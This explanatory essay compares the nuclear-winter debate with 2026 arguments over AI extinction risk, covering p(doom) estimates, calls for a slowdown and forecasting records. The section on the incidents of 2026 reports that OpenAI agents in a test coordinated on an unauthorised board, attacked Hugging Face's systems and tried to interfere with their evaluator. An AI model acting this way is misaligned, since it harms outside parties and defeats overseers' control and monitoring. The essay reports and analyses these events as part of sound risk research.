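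Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, think nuclear winter may be the case in which scientists' fears for human survival "most directly influenced global policy". They conclude that scientists must model extreme scenarios, because waiting to observe the disaster would be too late, and should advocate in public even when this is controversial. In support, they report that Gorbachev told Reagan in 1988 that Sagan had been "a major influence" on ending proliferation. A remark from 1988 would be better evidence than what Gorbachev told a journalist in 2000, but it still came after the 1987 treaty and may have been a courtesy. They also credit the theory with helping to inspire a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests and to keep the START talks going, which is more than historians have been able to document. Their case for public advocacy therefore relies on a policy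 success that may not have happened.

They are more cautious about numbers. They write that the size and timing of such risks cannot be stated precisely, and that public demand for precision has encouraged some people to make claims that later events did not support.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, that Sagan's activism had given people in the military a reason to wonder whether the many modelling choices were all biased in the same direction. Partly for this reason, Shulman had supported funding for more research on nuclear winter, and he especially valued work by critics that would expose the theory if it was wrong. The 2018 Los Alamos study of an India–Pakistan war was work of this kind. Others with frightening forecasts would also do well to support such research.

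### The estimates and what they measure

People who work on AI often state the danger as a probability, called p(doom), but they disagree about which outcomes it covers. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Two studies collected estimates from groups. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in late 2023. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, debated for months before giving their final estimates. The individual estimates in the table come from Axios, including *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

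| Who | When | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, survey median | 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of power, no time limit |
| AI specialists, tournament median | 2022 | 3% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Superforecasters, tournament median | 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction by 2100 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported 2026 | 10 to 20% | Extinction |
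| Elon Musk | Reported 2026 | Up to 20% | Extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | Reported 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined |

Amodei's 25 per cent is for a future that goes very badly, which most people could still survive, so it may not mean the same as Hinton's similar figure. Hubinger's 10 per cent covers only ten years, which makes it much more extreme than most of the others. If the danger were the same every year, it would be about 1 per cent a year. On the same assumption, the tournament's AI specialists put the danger at about 0.04 per cent a year and the superforecasters at about 0.005 per cent. Hubinger's estimate is more than 25 times the specialists' and more than 200 times the superforecasters'. These conversions only put the figures on a common scale, since the real danger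 surely changes from year to year and AI has advanced enormously since 2022.

The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked a different, randomly chosen group about the same outcome resulting from a human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent instead of 5. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second estimate should not have been higher than the first. The inconsistency suggests that many researchers were expressing serious concern without having worked out a number. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

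The survey still shows that the worry is common in the field. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and worried people may have been more likely to answer.

### The calls to slow down, July to December 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government for tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

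In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control.

Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan: outside evaluators with employee-level access would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Altman also promised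 to admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also endorsed the call, but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

President Trump refused. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that he saw AI as a contest with China and he and his allies called the concerns overblown or self-serving. But two weeks later he signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates for carrying it out, which the companies accepted at a White House meeting on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models.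 By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI.

Amodei went further on 30 November. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend). The company would also wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wanted federal law to require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits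 on how far a superintelligence might exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The official response had a similar result to the one in 1985, when Weinberger accepted that smoke might cool the climate but kept the existing weapons policy. Trump accepted some safety controls but kept the policy of building AI as fast as possible.

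### Judgements without a shared model

Scientists who doubted the TTAPS result could add winds, oceans and rain to a model and see how the predicted temperature changed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in May 2026 that new climate models were still producing insights. Nobody can test Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI catastrophe in this way, because he did not calculate it.

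The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came closer to a calculation in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also funded Robock's group. He divided the risk from power-seeking AI into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
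| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This ends in humanity permanently losing power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Soot estimates are also made by multiplying several factors, so errors in the same direction compound in both. Lowering each of the six probabilities by a fifth reduces the result to about 1.3 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

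A soot estimate, however, depends on quantities that people can measure. Aircraft that flew through the smoke over Kuwait measured how much soot burning oil gives off, and anyone could put the new figure into the TTAPS group's calculation. Some of Carlsmith's steps can be partly tested with similar evidence. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is a reason to expect powerful systems sooner. Experiments on whether training removes unwanted behaviour can show how hard alignment is for present models. But no measurement yet comes close to showing whether misaligned systems could overpower everybody,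 and a pessimist and a sceptic who agree on every other step can still differ a hundredfold on the probability of that one.

An AI estimate also covers more than TTAPS attempted. The group calculated what would happen if a war burned certain cities, and gave no probability for the war. A p(doom) includes the chance that people build a dangerous system and the chance that they handle it badly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to such numbers because developers and governments can change the size of the risk. He thinks it is wrong to see AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

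As he says, the risk depends on what people do. The same is true of nuclear war, and people need some idea of the size of a risk before they can decide how much to give up to reduce it. His own position has no calculation behind it either. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that he asserts this without arguing for it. Estimates would be more useful if they were conditional, such as the risk with present safeguards and the risk if the leading companies took another year. People could then argue about how much the extra year would reduce the risk.

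### One number for one outcome

When nuclear winter was announced in 1983, the public heard a single temperature, minus 25 °C, although the paper also gave milder figures for coasts and smaller wars. Critics discredited the worst-case assumptions by showing that a milder outcome was more likely. They cannot do the same to someone who says that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody, because that person already accepts that it probably won't. In this respect, people who give such estimates are more candid than Sagan was in his *Parade* article.

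The public may not understand these estimates the way people in AI laboratories do. Axios points out that inside a laboratory a 10 per cent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Refusing to board is sensible if the number is a real estimate. If it only means "I don't know", the people who use it should say so, because a government will treat an estimate very differently from an admission of uncertainty.

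A p(doom) also leaves out every disaster short of doom. By 1988 climate modellers had separate estimates of the cooling from light, moderate and heavy smoke. The forecasting tournament similarly included a lesser AI catastrophe, one that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The AI specialists gave this a 12 per cent chance by 2100, four times their figure for extinction, and the superforecasters gave it 2.1 per cent, more than five times theirs. Yet the argument of September 2026 was overwhelmingly about extinction. If later work makes extinction look unlikely, opponents of regulation may treat the lesser disasters as disproved too, much as people stopped worrying about famine after a nuclear war when they heard that July temperatures would stay above freezing.

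Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls every estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe a wild guess and thinks AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The gap between his view and Roman Yampolskiy's shows only how much the two men disagree, whereas the TTAPS group's 1990 range for soot described what might happen, given the uncertainty in its inputs.

### Warnings from the people who build it

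Critics of Sagan and his colleagues looked for a political motive because the scientists had no weapons to sell. AI developers are warning about their own products, so critics can easily point to a commercial motive. Warning that a technology might end the world makes it sound very powerful, and strict rules can burden small competitors more than large companies. Hubinger published his warning weeks before Anthropic offered its shares to the public, and according to Axios, many people took it for either a blunder or "fear marketing". Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people accuse his company of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

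*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical personal blog Tech Trenches, makes the case in detail. The blogger notes that outsiders never saw the original date for pretraining and will not see it begin, so the public has only Anthropic's word for the delay. The company had also described a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The blogger still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The 15.9 per cent rise in the share price on the day of the essay does not settle the matter, because funds that track MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock that day.

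A commercial motive doesn't explain some of the warnings well. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity in the company vested, so leaving to promote it would have lost him money. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Bengio is a university professor. Insiders also have information that the public lacks. Hubinger has seen how Anthropic's unreleased models behave, whereas Sagan's group worked out the effects of nuclear war from public information.

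The best way to answer either suspicion is to check the work. Other scientists checked TTAPS with their own models. Outsiders cannot replicate Anthropic, so they need access to the company itself. Embedded evaluators could do the checking, provided that they are free to publish what they find and the company cannot dismiss them for it. METR's review of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is an early example, though the company invited it.

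Unlike Sagan, AI developers can also act on their own warning, and people can judge them by what they give up. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blog thezvi argues that the company's standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate" and that by competing at the frontier it pushes its rivals to go faster.

### Slowing down and getting there first

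In 1985 officials used the prospect of nuclear winter to argue for missile defence, while Sagan used it to argue for deep cuts. Responses to the AI warning have split in the same way. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump answered the call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". If AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, no government will want its rival to have it first.

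Amodei wants American companies to slow down, but he also wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He therefore supports limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The Soviet government readily repeated Sagan's warning because it seemed to be an argument against American weapons. The Chinese government has less reason to repeat Amodei's warning, since he combines it with support for measures against China.

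How far the two aims conflict depends on the size of the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lead at six to seven months, and says it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not learn from American models and methods. On those figures, Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of the lead at most. The US would also regain some of the lost time, because a slowdown would leave Chinese companies with fewer new models to learn from. These are one newsletter's estimates of something companies on both sides keep secret, but they show that a moderate slowdown need not put China ahead.

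The argument for racing has a weakness that the argument for SDI did not. A missile shield, if it had worked, would have kept warheads from starting fires. Building powerful AI first creates the system that the warning is about. It makes the world safer only if the winner is more careful than the loser would have been and uses some of its lead to take precautions. Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", assumes that the winner will be more careful. Weinberger made a similar claim when he said that new, more accurate weapons would do less unintended damage than old ones. His claim was true within limits, but it gave him a reason to keep building weapons.

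### Forecasts that come due

Sagan's forecast for Kuwait failed publicly within months. Some people who now warn about AI have had similar failures. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists, and in 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. This had not happened across the industry by that September, though he later said it had come true at Anthropic and some other companies. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse, and released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

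Sceptics have not forecast AI progress any better. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute graded the first answers from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists had given 8.6 per cent. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. The institute also found no clear link between how accurately people had forecast the near-term questions and how much long-term danger they expected. A forecaster who was right about the speed of AI progress therefore deserves some trust on that subject, but little extra trust on the risk of extinction.

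The extinction estimates themselves are almost impossible to grade for accuracy. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks the danger over the next decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent, as Hubinger believes, or negligible. If everybody is still alive in 2036, that person should lower the chance that Hubinger was right only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because survival was likely either way. People learned far more about Sagan's judgement in a single summer, when the harvest did not freeze as he had warned it might.

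In September 2026 Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned AI agents could create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That period runs from March to September 2027. But he said only that sufficiently powerful agents could potentially do this, so if nothing happens he can say that he never predicted it. The biologists who wrote in 1983 that extinction "cannot be excluded" could have said the same. To make such a claim checkable, a forecaster would have to give probabilities for damage on that scale and for smaller amounts.

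### What the incidents of 2026 tested

No nuclear war has tested nuclear winter since 1983, so researchers have relied on evidence from wildfires and oil well fires. AI systems are already in use, and researchers can study their failures. The Hugging Face attack is the most important case so far. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, but the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

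This is good evidence that AI agents can leave their assigned task, cooperate in large numbers and damage real systems outside the test, and that a leading company can fail to notice for a week. Sceptics could once call these claims speculative. The remedy depends heavily on whether such cases come from uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, a distinction Alberto considers irrelevant. A company can fix a badly sealed test environment in weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to train agents that would not attack even when they could.

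The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That fits the theory that training can give a system goals its makers did not intend, but it is very different from a wish to harm people. OpenAI also contained the agents. Axios explains that, to threaten humanity, AI would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review by a large group of experts, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. The report appeared in February, before the attack, but the attack does not contradict its conclusion.

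The Hugging Face attack is comparable to the Canadian wildfires of 2017. The wildfires confirmed one step in the theory of nuclear winter, that sunlight can loft smoke, but did not settle what a burning city would do. The attack likewise confirmed one step in the argument for AI catastrophe and left the size of the danger open. An important difference is that AI agents, unlike wildfires, are getting closer to the danger people fear, because companies are deliberately making them more capable. Each year's incidents are therefore evidence about systems a little closer to the feared ones.

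### Experiments on extreme messages

The nuclear freeze movement hoped that Sagan's demands would make its own look moderate. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this kind of radical flank effect in 2022, in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because this made the moderate group seem more reasonable. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

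A study of real protests had a similar result. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted a motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from about 50 to about 53 per cent, and it tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news may have contributed to the rise.

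These results apply only partly to nuclear winter and AI. Sagan, Coxon and Hubinger made extreme claims, and Sanders made an extreme demand, but none of them used extreme tactics. If Simpson and colleagues are right that tactics produce the contrast, a call to ban superintelligence should do little to make Amodei's slowdown look moderate. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, while officials make the decisions about warheads and AI.

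In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more throughout. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. But the experiments measured concern straight after people read a few headlines, and greater concern does not necessarily change how people vote. In Ingram's survey, a minute with graphics about nuclear winter changed support for a nuclear strike by only about three percentage points.

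None of these experiments tests how a failed forecast affects trust, which mattered most after Kuwait. The nearest evidence comes from tornadoes in the United States, which Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 had killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths, presumably because residents had learned to ignore the sirens. However, those residents had heard many warnings and could compare them with what followed, and nobody has a similar record for warnings of extinction.

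### The effect in Washington so far

The order of events in 2026 is at least consistent with the alarm having helped. Coxon and Hubinger published their warnings in early September, and the White House had a safety accord by the end of the month. But the July attack had already given officials a concrete reason to act, and Axios notes that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before they heard about extinction. As with Gorbachev and the treaties, documents from before the decision would be needed to show which of these influenced it.

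Voters then swung to the Democrats in the November congressional elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, an advocate of strong regulation, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the swing. He cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. By his count, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat in favour, a law that Trump opposed would need the votes of as many as 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

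Wiblin therefore expects the first successes to be measures that both parties already like. His leading examples are tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and rules that force companies to protect their models from theft by China. Both would suit a country whether it meant to slow down or to win the AI race.
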